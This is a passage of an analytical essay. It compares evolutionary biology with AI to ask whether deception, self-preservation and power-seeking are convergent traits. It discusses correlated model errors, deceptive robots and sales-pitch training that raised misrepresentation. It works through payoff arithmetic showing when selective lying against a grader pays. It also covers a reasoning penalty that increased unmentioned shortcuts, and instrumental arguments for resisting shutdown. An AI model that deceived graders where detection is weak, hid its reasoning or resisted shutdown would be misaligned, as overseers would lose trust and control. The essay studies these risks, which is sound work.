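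Statisticians have a standard way of discounting cases that resemble each other. If each of n cases has the same correlation ρ with every other, their average is only as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose that 16 models all show a trait, the number of models in a well-known test for blackmail, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. They count as

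16 / (1 + 15 × 0.8) = 16 / 13 ≈ 1.2

independent cases. Testing more models would hardly help, because at this correlation the total can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, however many we test. Reducing the correlation helps much more. At 0.2, the same 16 models would count as four.

The 0.8 figure is only an illustration for motives, but research on models' mistakes suggests it isn't extreme. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model.

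Convergent traits may be getting harder to tell from historical accidents as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

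However, we can't simply put these correlations into the formula, because similar models don't always have a shared origin. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that pooling the estimates of 15 models did not reduce their typical bias, whereas pooling would have cut independent biases almost fourfold. The models might have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, or something about the questions might have led them all to the same errors.

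Models can be alike because they share origins or because they converged. If a problem has only one good solution, unrelated systems will tend to find it, and their agreement is then evidence of convergence. We should discount only the part of the likeness that comes from shared origins, but comparing finished models doesn't tell us how large that part is.

Family trees of models might help separate convergent traits from historical accidents. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from genetics to reconstruct the relationships between models from their outputs, treating a prompt like a gene and the model's continuation like a variant of that gene. The method correctly recovers known families. But models from different families can still have been trained on the same websites, and in the study of pooled estimates, models from the same family didn't make noticeably more similar errors than models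 from different families.

### Agents that have read nothing

Training agents without any human data would remove this link. If networks with random starting parameters learned by trial and error in a simulated world and began to mislead rivals or stockpile supplies, they couldn't have picked up the habit from novels or articles about dangerous AI. A few such cases could therefore be stronger evidence of convergence than dozens of language models that behave the same way.

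All the agents would still live in worlds designed by people. If only a bluffer can win a game, successful agents will bluff, and we learn mainly that the designers rewarded bluffing. We would learn more if deception appeared in a world that researchers had built for another purpose, and disappeared when they changed the rules so that it no longer helped the agents succeed.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because we learn little from the absence of a trait in an agent that isn't capable of it. The agents that Brown and Young trained to find coloured shapes had read no human text, but nobody would expect them to deceive anyone, because nothing suggests that they could represent another's beliefs. The most capable general-purpose agents are currently built on language models, so the agents best able to show complex motives are also the most likely to have inherited them from human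 text.

Researchers can also train agents on different tasks. If agents trained separately to build, explore or deliver goods all learn to protect themselves, no single task's reward explains it. Some of the objectives should make survival useless, for example by giving the whole reward for a task that ends with the agent switching itself off. If that agent also resisted an earlier shutdown that didn't reduce its reward, the usefulness of survival would be a poor explanation for its resistance.

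Repeating a training run with a different random seed, which typically changes the network's starting parameters, is the nearest equivalent to Lenski's twelve flasks. It tests Beatty's first kind of contingency, unpredictability. *Predicting species emergence in simulated complex pre-biotic networks* ran a simulation of early chemistry ten times at each setting, using a different seed each time. The runs differed in detail but settled into very similar mixtures of molecules. Because the ten runs had the same chemistry, their agreement couldn't show what would happen under a different one. Similarly, training runs that differ only in their seeds can't show what would happen with different data, a different design or a different reward.

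Developers could borrow Blount's method to test whether a trait depends on the model's starting point. They routinely save copies of a model during training, much as Lenski's laboratory freezes bacteria. They could use the same reinforcement learning to train copies from early and late in pretraining, as well as models pretrained on text without stories about scheming machines. Early copies would learn more slowly, so developers would have to compare models that had become equally good at the task.

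If self-preservation emerged from every starting point, that would be good evidence of convergence. If it emerged only in models trained on a lot of text about people and AI systems trying to survive, it would be more like citrate use in Ara-3, which needed a particular history. Developers would still have to worry about it, since most of their models have that history, but they would have a reason to try changing the training data.

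## Plausible evolutionary stories and how they mislead

It is easy to think of a use for almost any trait and then mistake that use for the reason the trait exists. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many biologists of this mistake in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The title refers to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best and that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

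Gould and Lewontin criticized a way of working that they called the adaptationist programme. A biologist who follows it divides an organism into traits and asks what each one is for. A giraffe's long neck, for instance, might have evolved for reaching high leaves. If that explanation fails, perhaps males with longer necks won more fights over females. If that fails too, the biologist assumes there is some other advantage that nobody has found yet. The biologist gives up each failed explanation but keeps assuming that the neck is an adaptation, so no observation can show that it isn't.

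Biologists can divide an organism into the wrong traits before they propose a use for any of them. Gould and Lewontin regarded the human chin as the product of two growing regions of the jaw, not as a separate trait that selection had shaped. People who study AI can make the same mistake. They might group resisting shutdown, copying files and asking for more time as "self-preservation", but explaining all three with one evolutionary story assumes that they have the same cause.

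### Traits without a use

Spandrels, in Gould and Lewontin's sense, are the tapering triangular spaces left over whenever a dome is set on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the mosaics. Biologists use the word for by-products of traits that selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* gives the female orgasm as a possible example, because selection strongly favoured orgasm in males, who would not otherwise reproduce, and the tissue responsible for it forms in embryos long before the sexes differ.

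A trait can also spread by luck, since chance affects which individuals leave offspring. Biologists call this drift. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, give a standard rule for when it matters. If a variant has a small fitness advantage s in a population of effective size N (roughly, the number that breed), selection hardly affects the outcome when

2Ns ≪ 1

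If a genetic variant has an advantage of 0.01%, then 2Ns (twice the population size times the advantage) is 0.1 in a population of 500, so chance determines what happens to the variant. The same advantage gives a 2Ns of 100 in a population of 500,000, which is large enough for selection to determine the outcome.

A genetic constraint can prevent a trait that selection favours from spreading to everyone. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies are seriously ill. When both parents have one copy, on average only half their children will also have one copy, so the whole population can never have this protective combination.

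AI has counterparts to all of these. Gemini's panic while playing Pokémon looks like a by-product of learning to predict people. If two motives earn the same reward, the random numbers at the start of a training run may affect which one becomes stronger. And language models became known for miscounting the letters in words. They receive text as tokens rather than letters, which is a simpler explanation than supposing that graders rewarded speed over care.

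### The defence of adaptationism

The biologist Ernst Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed with Gould and Lewontin's attack on unsupported adaptive stories, but defended trying another when one fails. Researchers who wanted to know how birds find their way investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, as scientists in any field would. Mayr argued that biologists should try selection first and turn to chance only when other explanations have failed, because they can show that selection would favour a trait but can probably never prove that it arose by chance. Asking what a part is for has also led to discoveries. William Harvey, for example, discovered that blood circulates partly by asking why veins have valves.

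The comparison with birds is fair only if biologists can test their stories too. Researchers can hide the sun from a bird and see whether it gets lost, but they can't take tall trees away from the ancestors of giraffes. One of Mayr's own examples allows a different kind of test. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kinds of mammals or birds often have similar bristles, apparently because the bristles suit the host's hair. The match is so close that an expert can glance at an unfamiliar flea and describe some features of its host. Biologists can therefore test the story by using it to make predictions about fleas that nobody had examined when it was proposed.

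The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that selection alone explains most traits from the advice to look for a selective explanation first. Mayr rejected the claim but followed the advice. The same position makes sense for AI. A good argument that self-preservation is useful gives researchers a reason to test whether AI systems have that motive, but it doesn't replace the test.

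The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended adaptationism in 1983 in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*. He recommended studying animals such as vervet monkeys by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires, and saw this as closely related to assuming that selection has designed an organism well. Careless users of either method can fool themselves, but Dennett did not think this was a fundamental objection. People take a similar approach when they predict an AI's behaviour by asking what would serve its goals. The prediction is legitimate as long as they are prepared to find it wrong.

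The biologist John Maynard Smith defended optimality models, which calculate the trait that would give the highest fitness under stated constraints. In his view these models help biologists to understand adaptations and the constraints on them, and aren't meant to prove that selection produces the best possible result. One such model, published by W. D. Hamilton in 1967, applies to small wasps whose young mate with one another before leaving the place where they hatched. If n mothers lay their eggs there, the best proportion of sons in the simplest version is

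(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted share of sons is 25% with two mothers and 45% with ten. When there are few mothers, sons compete mostly with their own brothers for mates, so extra sons add few grandchildren.

Orzack and Sober wanted a stricter test of such models. They distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in it, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is enough to explain it. To test the strongest claim, they compared a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out influences such as drift, with one that also includes those influences. Selection is enough if adding them would not significantly improve the censored model's predictions.

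Matching a trend isn't enough. If the wasps had 35% sons with two mothers and 40% with ten, the proportion would rise as Hamilton predicted, but both figures would be wrong. Orzack and Sober also required individuals to match the prediction. If two mothers share each site, and half of all mothers produce 10% sons while the other half produce 40%, the average is the predicted 25%, but no mother produces 25% sons.

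They found only four papers that checked both the numbers and the individuals, despite an extensive search of the literature. *Testing Adaptationism* (Brandon and Rausher, 1996, reprinted in 2017) called their proposal "seriously flawed", partly because whether a trait is the best available is a separate question from how much selection mattered. Peter Godfrey-Smith noted that the model with more influences usually fits better simply because it is more complex. Still, *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) reported that most population biologists had absorbed the original critique.

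### Harari's four billion years

Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a transcript of the Davos session, quotes Harari as saying that anything that wants to survive "learns to lie and manipulate". Harari presented this as a lesson of four billion years of evolution. He added that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive and that AIs had already learned to lie.

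The lesson's scope depends on what "wants" means. Heylighen describes a plant that sends its roots deeper for water as pursuing a goal. If that counts as wanting to survive, the lesson covers nearly everything that has ever lived, and it looks false, because an oak can live for centuries without manipulating anyone. If wanting requires a mind, the lesson covers only some animals, and since animals have existed for well under a billion years, most of Harari's four billion years are irrelevant. He can't easily choose the narrower meaning, because he said in the same speech that AIs have neither a body nor a mind. The will to survive that he attributes to them must then be something a mindless thing can have, so the oak is still a counterexample.

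The word "learns" is also a problem. Some harmless butterflies look like poisonous ones, and Mayr found such mimicry very convincing evidence of selection because the mimics vary from place to place exactly as the poisonous species do. The mimicry evolved because predators ate more of the individuals whose disguise was poor. No butterfly learned to deceive or had to want to. Mimicry shows that selection can favour deception when it works, which is a good reason to ask whether an AI's grader rewards it, but it doesn't show that an individual that wants to survive will learn to deceive.

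It is hard to say what would refute Harari's claim. If someone offered an earthworm as a counterexample, Harari's defenders could reply that earthworms don't really want to survive, or that being the colour of soil is a kind of lie. These replies protect the claim in the same way as inventing another use for the giraffe's neck. A claim that most species of social mammal mislead rivals about food would be easier to refute but much less useful for predicting AI.

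Even if AI systems want to survive, they may lie for other reasons. Harari has often told the story of how GPT-4 sought a human worker's help with a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it the false name Mary Brown, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The lie helped with an assigned task, and nothing threatened the model's survival.

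The essay instead suggests that the excuse was statistically likely because people with poor sight often complain about captchas online. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a story until someone tests it, perhaps by training a model without those complaints.

### Reassuring stories

Heylighen's argument that AI will be submissive because people select it for usefulness has counterexamples, as Harari's does. People have kept honeybees for thousands of years because they are useful, and bees still sting. Cats were useful for catching mice, and few owners would call cats submissive. To make the argument work, we would have to show that submissiveness is part of what makes an AI useful and that users can recognise it.

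Heylighen also holds that language models absorb human values from text. This makes the view harder to refute, because it can attribute a model's obedience to selection by users and its refusals to absorbed values. It also raises the question of why a model would absorb people's values but not their wish to go on living. Heylighen answers that living things die unless they maintain themselves, while a language model doesn't need to maintain itself. That explains why the model's own circumstances wouldn't produce the wish, but not why the model couldn't absorb it from human text.

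The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, thinks an AI would need a body that it had to maintain before it could care about surviving. Everything we know to care about its survival has such a body, but is also a living thing that evolved, so we can't tell from these cases whether the body, evolution or something else is responsible. If an agent without a body fought hard to avoid being switched off, someone who shared Di Paolo's view could still say that it didn't really care. But the view would then be about the nature of caring and would no longer reassure anyone about what the agent might do.

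In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence always leads to such behaviour. But predicting that an AI would also just fetch the coffee means reasoning from its likeness to humans, and we would need to know that it shares whatever makes people content to do only that.

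### Training the model again without the pressure

AI developers can often repeat a training run without the pressure that supposedly produced a trait, an experiment researchers call an ablation. Palaeontologists have no equivalent, because they can't rerun the evolution of giraffes in a world without tall trees.

Suppose a coding agent conceals 30% of its failed tests, and someone proposes that it does so because its grader rewarded concealment. Researchers could go back to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning and train it again in three ways:

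- with the original grader;
- with a repaired grader that no longer rewards concealment;
- with the original grader after an unrelated change of similar size, such as a new way of scoring the layout of the code.

The unrelated change matters because almost any change to training might alter the agent's behaviour a little. The researchers would repeat each version with several random seeds, compare agents equally good at coding, and count concealed failures on tasks chosen in advance.

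If concealment fell to 5% with the repaired grader and stayed near 30% otherwise, the reward would explain most of the concealment. If it stayed near 30% in every version, the proposed explanation would probably be wrong, and human text would be a more likely cause. If it ranged from almost zero to 60% across runs that differed only in their seeds, chance would have played a large part.

This ablation removes selection and keeps the other influences, the reverse of Orzack and Sober's censored model. The ablation can therefore show that the reward was necessary in that setting, but not that it was enough. The agent might never have tried concealment if it hadn't read about people who hid their mistakes. An ablation can also miss a real cause if there is a second one. If users' ratings reward concealment too, repairing the grader might change very little.

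The insecure-code experiments of 2025 are an example of an ablation that changed the data. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly malicious, so the insecure code was responsible for the malice in the model trained on it. But if practice at causing harm simply produced a wish to cause harm, the model would also have become broadly malicious in the version where users had asked for the insecure code, and it did not. Anthropic's experiment on cheating with Claude is evidence against that explanation in the same way.

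The 2026 experiment bears more directly on Harari's claim. It varied how much pretraining text described badly behaved AI, and the finished assistant's behaviour changed with the text. Some of the behaviour attributed to a general law of evolution may therefore come from what people have written about machines. The experiment doesn't show how much bad behaviour would remain in a model trained on no such text.

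Cost limits what researchers can test this way. Few could afford to repeat the pretraining of a leading model, and a smaller model may not be capable of showing the trait being studied. Repeating only the later training stages from a saved copy is cheaper, but every version then inherits whatever the model learned in pretraining.

Anyone who claims that a trait is convergent should at least say in advance which behaviour they mean and how to measure it, which pressure favours it, and which systems the claim covers. They should also say how much the behaviour should change when researchers remove the pressure, and what result would make them abandon the claim. For lying, the prediction might be that agents whose graders miss a tenth of false reports will make at least three times as many false reports as otherwise identical agents whose graders catch them all. The prediction would fail if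 this didn't hold in at least four out of five model families with substantially different pretraining data.

This prediction isn't about survival. To make it so, Harari's defenders would also have to predict, for example, that the agents will lie more often when the truth would get them shut down than when it would lose them the same amount of reward without a shutdown.

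## Deception

**Functional deception** is a signal that benefits its sender by misleading whoever receives it. A harmless butterfly that looks poisonous deceives birds this way, and the benefit is offspring. For a pattern inside a neural network, the benefit would be reward. A child who lies to a parent about breaking a vase also fits this definition, but intentional lying is narrower. The liar has to believe one thing and try to make someone else believe another, which the butterfly doesn't need to do.

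Selection acts on a signal's effects, so we can use shared selection pressures to predict functional deception in an AI, but not lying in the full sense. To predict lying, we also need evidence that the AI represents what others believe and aims to change it.

Behaviour alone rarely provides that evidence. Scrub jays that have hidden food in front of another bird will hide it again somewhere else. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, describe a dispute over whether the jays understand what the other bird saw or have simply learned to move food after being watched. Moving the food makes it safer under either explanation. Ravens hide food faster when they hear another raven near a peephole, even if they can't see the other bird, yet they don't choose spots out of the peephole's view. Abdai and Miklósi think it is too early to name the mental state behind such behaviour.

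### When deception pays

Deception needs a conflict of interest, since a sender who wants the same outcome as the receiver would only hurt itself by misleading the receiver. It also needs a receiver who acts on signals and doesn't catch every false one.

Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains 1 and a detected one costs 4. If the chance of detection is p, the average gain from lying is

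(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

Lying therefore benefits the liar on average only while the chance of detection is below 20%. This threshold is the gain from lying undetected divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. With a gain of 1, raising the loss from 4 to 9 would lower the threshold to 10%.

An agent that can guess which reports a grader will check can do better by lying selectively. Suppose the grader catches 60% of false reports about short tasks but only 5% of those about long ones, and half the tasks are short. The overall detection rate is 32.5%, so an agent that always lies loses an average of 0.625 per task. An agent that lies only about long tasks gains an average of 0.75 per long task. A grader whose overall detection rate is well above the threshold can therefore still reward deception.

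Detecting deception also takes resources, which someone has to supply. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated agents who could contribute to a shared fund in groups of five. The fund tripled each contribution and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.6 of every unit. Punishers could fine agents who openly contributed nothing. Deceivers avoided this fine by pretending to contribute, but were penalized if an interrogator caught them. Each investigation reduced the interrogator's own payoff. Cooperation recovered when the simulation included agents who investigated both open free-riding and deception, case by case.

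### Robots that misled each other

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots in an arena three metres square. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the other robots, without losing points. Only eight of a colony's ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

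Each robot's genome set the strengths of 30 connections that ran directly from its sensors to its motors and light. The first generation had random genomes. The researchers ran 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations, breeding each generation from the most successful fifth of the previous one. They varied whether a colony's robots were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether success was measured by individual or colony score. They repeated each version 20 times and compared it with colonies whose lights they had disabled.

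| Robots in a colony | Researchers bred from | Effect of having lights on the colony's score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The best colonies | Higher |
| Identical | The best individuals | Higher |
| Unrelated | The best colonies | Higher |
| Unrelated | The best individuals | Lower |

Unrelated robots bred for individual success evolved to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20 repeats, the other robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there, and following it helped robots find food. Once robots had evolved to follow blue light, any robot could draw rivals away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as we would expect if following it had stopped being useful.

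Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots bred for individual success. At first the robots had their lights on about half the time wherever they were. The lights revealed the most about the food's location at generation 16, after which the robots began to turn them off near it. By the end, robots at the food had their lights on only about 12% of the time. This is concealment more than deception, since the robots withheld a clue rather than giving a false one, but it came from the same competition for space.

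Some robots kept revealing the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up beside it, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the lights became less informative, other robots responded to them less, so a robot that lit up beside the food was at less of a disadvantage. Selection against lighting up there became too weak to remove the remaining variation. If the same holds for AI, deception should partly limit itself wherever receivers can learn to ignore a signal.

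Nobody had rewarded these robots for misleading others, and they had not learned about deception from human writing. Their networks had only 30 connections and no hidden layers, so they could hardly have represented another robot's beliefs. The deception did not appear when the colony's members were identical or shared in the colony's success, which is strong evidence that conflict caused it. The 20 repeats are weaker evidence of independent origins, because they all used the same robot in the same arena.

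McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved networks that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Some came to resemble "false cooperators", which cooperate first and then stop. In one of the games, a false cooperator facing a partner that copies its last move earns 6 and then 7 in the first two rounds, whereas open defection earns 7 and then 2. Over many rounds, steady cooperation with such a partner would earn more than either, so false cooperation is advantageous only against some partners or in short encounters.

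### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for an audience. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

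A separate model checked the messages for problems. These are the percentages it flagged before and after the second kind of training:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
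| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases sound larger in relative terms. The 188.6% rise that the paper reports in Qwen's social media disinformation is about three extra posts in every hundred. Llama's social media disinformation fell even though its posts became more popular, so audiences don't always favour falsehood.

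The result is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it mislead more often, but weaker evidence that the misleading claims pleased the audience. When people compared sales pitches, they chose the trained Llama's over the untrained one's 56.2% of the time. But the checker flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if all of those had won, they would have raised a 50% success rate by only about 1.3 percentage points. Unless the checker missed many misleading pitches, most of the advantage must have come from something else. After the simpler kind of training, Qwen's pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

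Some of the increase may therefore be a by-product of training for lively writing. One trained model's output described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description and could well help to sell the watch. Another model's post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. People seem unlikely to prefer a post for that change, so it looks more like a careless error. Training another copy on messages picked at random would show how much of the increase depends on the audience's choices.

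The simulated customers also judged the pitches without receiving the goods. A buyer who expected silicone and got hard plastic might return the case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. In terms of the threshold, El and Zou's audience detected almost nothing, so their experiment is better evidence of what happens when nobody checks than of how markets behave in general.

### When evaluators decide which AI systems reproduce

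The stakes would be higher if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case, with humans deciding how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That allocation is the system's fitness. In one version, fitness is the sum of two parts,

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from genuine capability and f_D from deceiving the human evaluators. Systems pass on the two parts independently. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which will only ever make more copies of itself. Locking preserves good designs. Without such assumptions fitness needn't rise at all, but with them the population's average approaches the highest value that any design can reach.

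When fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and deception, both contributions must approach their maximums as average fitness approaches its own. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2. A population with an average fitness of 11.9 must then get an average of at least 1.9 from deception. High capability doesn't make up for honesty, because an equally capable system that also deceives would have higher fitness.

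The conclusion depends on some form of deception having a higher expected payoff than honesty. With the earlier payoffs, the expected payoff is −0.5 for a deception that evaluators catch 30% of the time, 0.75 for one they catch 5% of the time, and zero for honesty. Selection would therefore remove the more detectable deception and spread the subtler one. Better evaluators could push the population towards honesty, but only if they caught more than a fifth of even the subtlest deceptions. If they caught fewer, they would mostly be selecting for subtler deception.

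As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Systems would then have no judge they could gain from persuading. Harris acknowledges that they could still exploit flaws in the criteria. A program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers fools no judge, but its score still misleads the developers who read it, so gaming a test is closer to deceiving people than the proposal implies. Much of what people want from AI, such as sound advice, also has no objective test.

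Where developers must rely on judgement, they can try to improve it. In the most complex version of Eicher's simulation of models and their beliefs, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators became better at recognising real value and the tests also changed over time. Punishing what evaluators notice can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning cut its talk of shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

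### Whether a deceiver needs a stake

Boudry objects that none of this is deception when a language model does it. He argues that in biology, a deceiver gains something at the receiver's expense. A moth with false markings on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, and its genes have no intentions, but the genes have an interest in the disguise because their future numbers depend on whether it works. Boudry thinks a deployed language model has no such interest, so he concludes that it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

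But whenever training rewards misleading answers, it supplies the feedback that Boudry asks for. Whatever produced those answers gains influence without needing to be aware of it, just as the moth's genes do.

Deceptive behaviour doesn't stop when the feedback that produced it stops. A moth that will never breed again still has markings that fool birds. Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as they had in the simulation although they were no longer competing to reproduce. A robot that had evolved to light up away from the food would go on misleading others. Likewise, a deployed model could deceive because deception was rewarded during training, even if it gains nothing from deceiving now.

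Boudry's argument is stronger on what we can infer from deception. A model that learned to exaggerate because exaggeration scored well may have no aim of its own that the exaggeration serves, and we have no reason to expect it to invent new lies to protect itself, as a schemer would. A misleading sales pitch therefore isn't evidence of scheming, though the customer ends up with the wrong watch case either way.

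### What is convergent and what comes from human text

Functional deception does well on most of the tests for a convergent trait. It has arisen in butterflies, in robots and in networks playing games, from very different starting points. It solves a problem that we can describe without mentioning deception, which is that a sender does better if a receiver acts against the receiver's own interests. Among the robots, it did not appear where sender and receiver had no such conflict of interest. It does worst on the last test, because a sender can also solve the problem by staying silent, using force, or finding an arrangement that suits both sides.

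The methods of deception are much less predictable. Even honest signals varied among Floreano's robots. In colonies of identical robots bred for the colony's success, the robots evolved to mark food with blue light in 12 of the 20 repeats and poison in the other eight. None of the 20 switched in the last 200 generations, although marking food worked better. The meaning of the light depended on the history of each repeat, and the way a language model misleads people will surely depend on its history too.

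For language models, that history is mostly human text. Llama didn't need simulated voters to teach it how to attack "the radical progressive left", because people had already written such things many times. Human text probably also affects how often a model misleads before selection. Llama's rate of election disinformation was 5.1% before it competed for votes and 6.4% afterwards, so about four-fifths of the final rate was there at the start. For Qwen's social media posts, the share was only about a third. These shares are rough, because the starting rates also reflect earlier post-training and honest mistakes, but they suggest that selection often amplifies a habit the model already has.

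Intentional lying is harder to attribute to either shared selection pressures or shared psychology alone. A language model has far more capacity than a robot with 30 connections to represent what people believe, and it acquired much of that capacity by learning to predict human writing. Reinforcement learning could then train the model to use this capacity for deception, if understanding the grader's beliefs helped it mislead the grader. In that case, the ability would come largely from human text, but selection would explain why the model used it to deceive.

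None of this deception required the will to survive that Harari links with lying. We should expect AI systems to mislead people wherever doing so raises a score and usually goes unnoticed, whether or not the systems resemble us. Repeating El and Zou's experiment with customers who choose again after using the product could test this. If conflicting interests and poor detection are responsible, misrepresentation should rise much less, as it did among the robots when their interests coincided. If it rises just as much, habits learned from human advertising would better explain it.

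## Resource acquisition, self-preservation and dominance

An AI that doesn't care about surviving might still resist shutdown, because it can't finish its work once it is off. Hinton gave this reason to a Quanta Magazine writer. It comes from the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play once it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. It will also gather space, time, energy and matter to help it play, even if that harms others.

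In premises, the argument runs:

1. The AI has a goal that depends on what happens later.
2. Staying on and having more resources would make it more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The AI can see this, and nothing else it cares about outweighs it.
4. So it will try to stay on and gather resources.

None of these premises involves evolution or human minds. The robot needs only a goal and some foresight. It needn't have evolved, fear death, or have learned that fear from reading about people. Evidence that an AI has no feelings, or that its training never selected for survival, therefore doesn't count against the argument. The tendencies Omohundro calls "drives" are really instrumental goals, since the robot should stop trying to stay on once that no longer helps it play chess.

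Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. He noted that software can copy itself, so an AI may have little reason to protect one copy if another system with the same goal carries on. It may then have more reason to keep its goal unchanged than to survive, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Resources can be useful even for a modest goal. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, unless checking conflicted with something else it cared about.

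### One outcome against three

Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four outcomes a value at random. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is the better choice three times in four.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their proof swaps values between outcomes, so it doesn't need to assume any particular distribution of values. For example, the values 10, 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six of these, so the other 18 favour staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers. Similarly, most ways of assigning values to the possible states of Pac-Man make it best not to die immediately, even though few of them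 resemble the game's real scoring.

Staying on has the advantage because the AI can choose among the outcomes later. If staying on led to one of the three outcomes at random, and we drew all the values uniformly between 0 and 1, the AI would be equally likely to prefer shutdown or staying on. The AI also has to care about the future. An AI that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the single state before the three-way choice, and the odds would again be even.

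### Whether goals are random draws

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, an objection Thorstad (2026) makes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The paper's example is a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, but would rob her if we swapped the two values. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, three-quarters of the possible arrangements of values favour a crime, the same fraction that favours staying on in the shutdown example. This doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing. Thorstad thinks training is similar, though less reliable. Amodei's view that models inherit many humanlike motives is another reason to doubt that an AI's goals are random.

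Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* replies more directly by drawing only from the goals that fit an agent's training. If nobody tried to shut the agent down in training, its rewards do little to determine how it values shutdown, and many of the goals that fit will favour avoiding it. This is a better argument, but it still depends on an assumption about which of those goals training tends to produce. Human text, the order of training and the developers' instructions all affect that.

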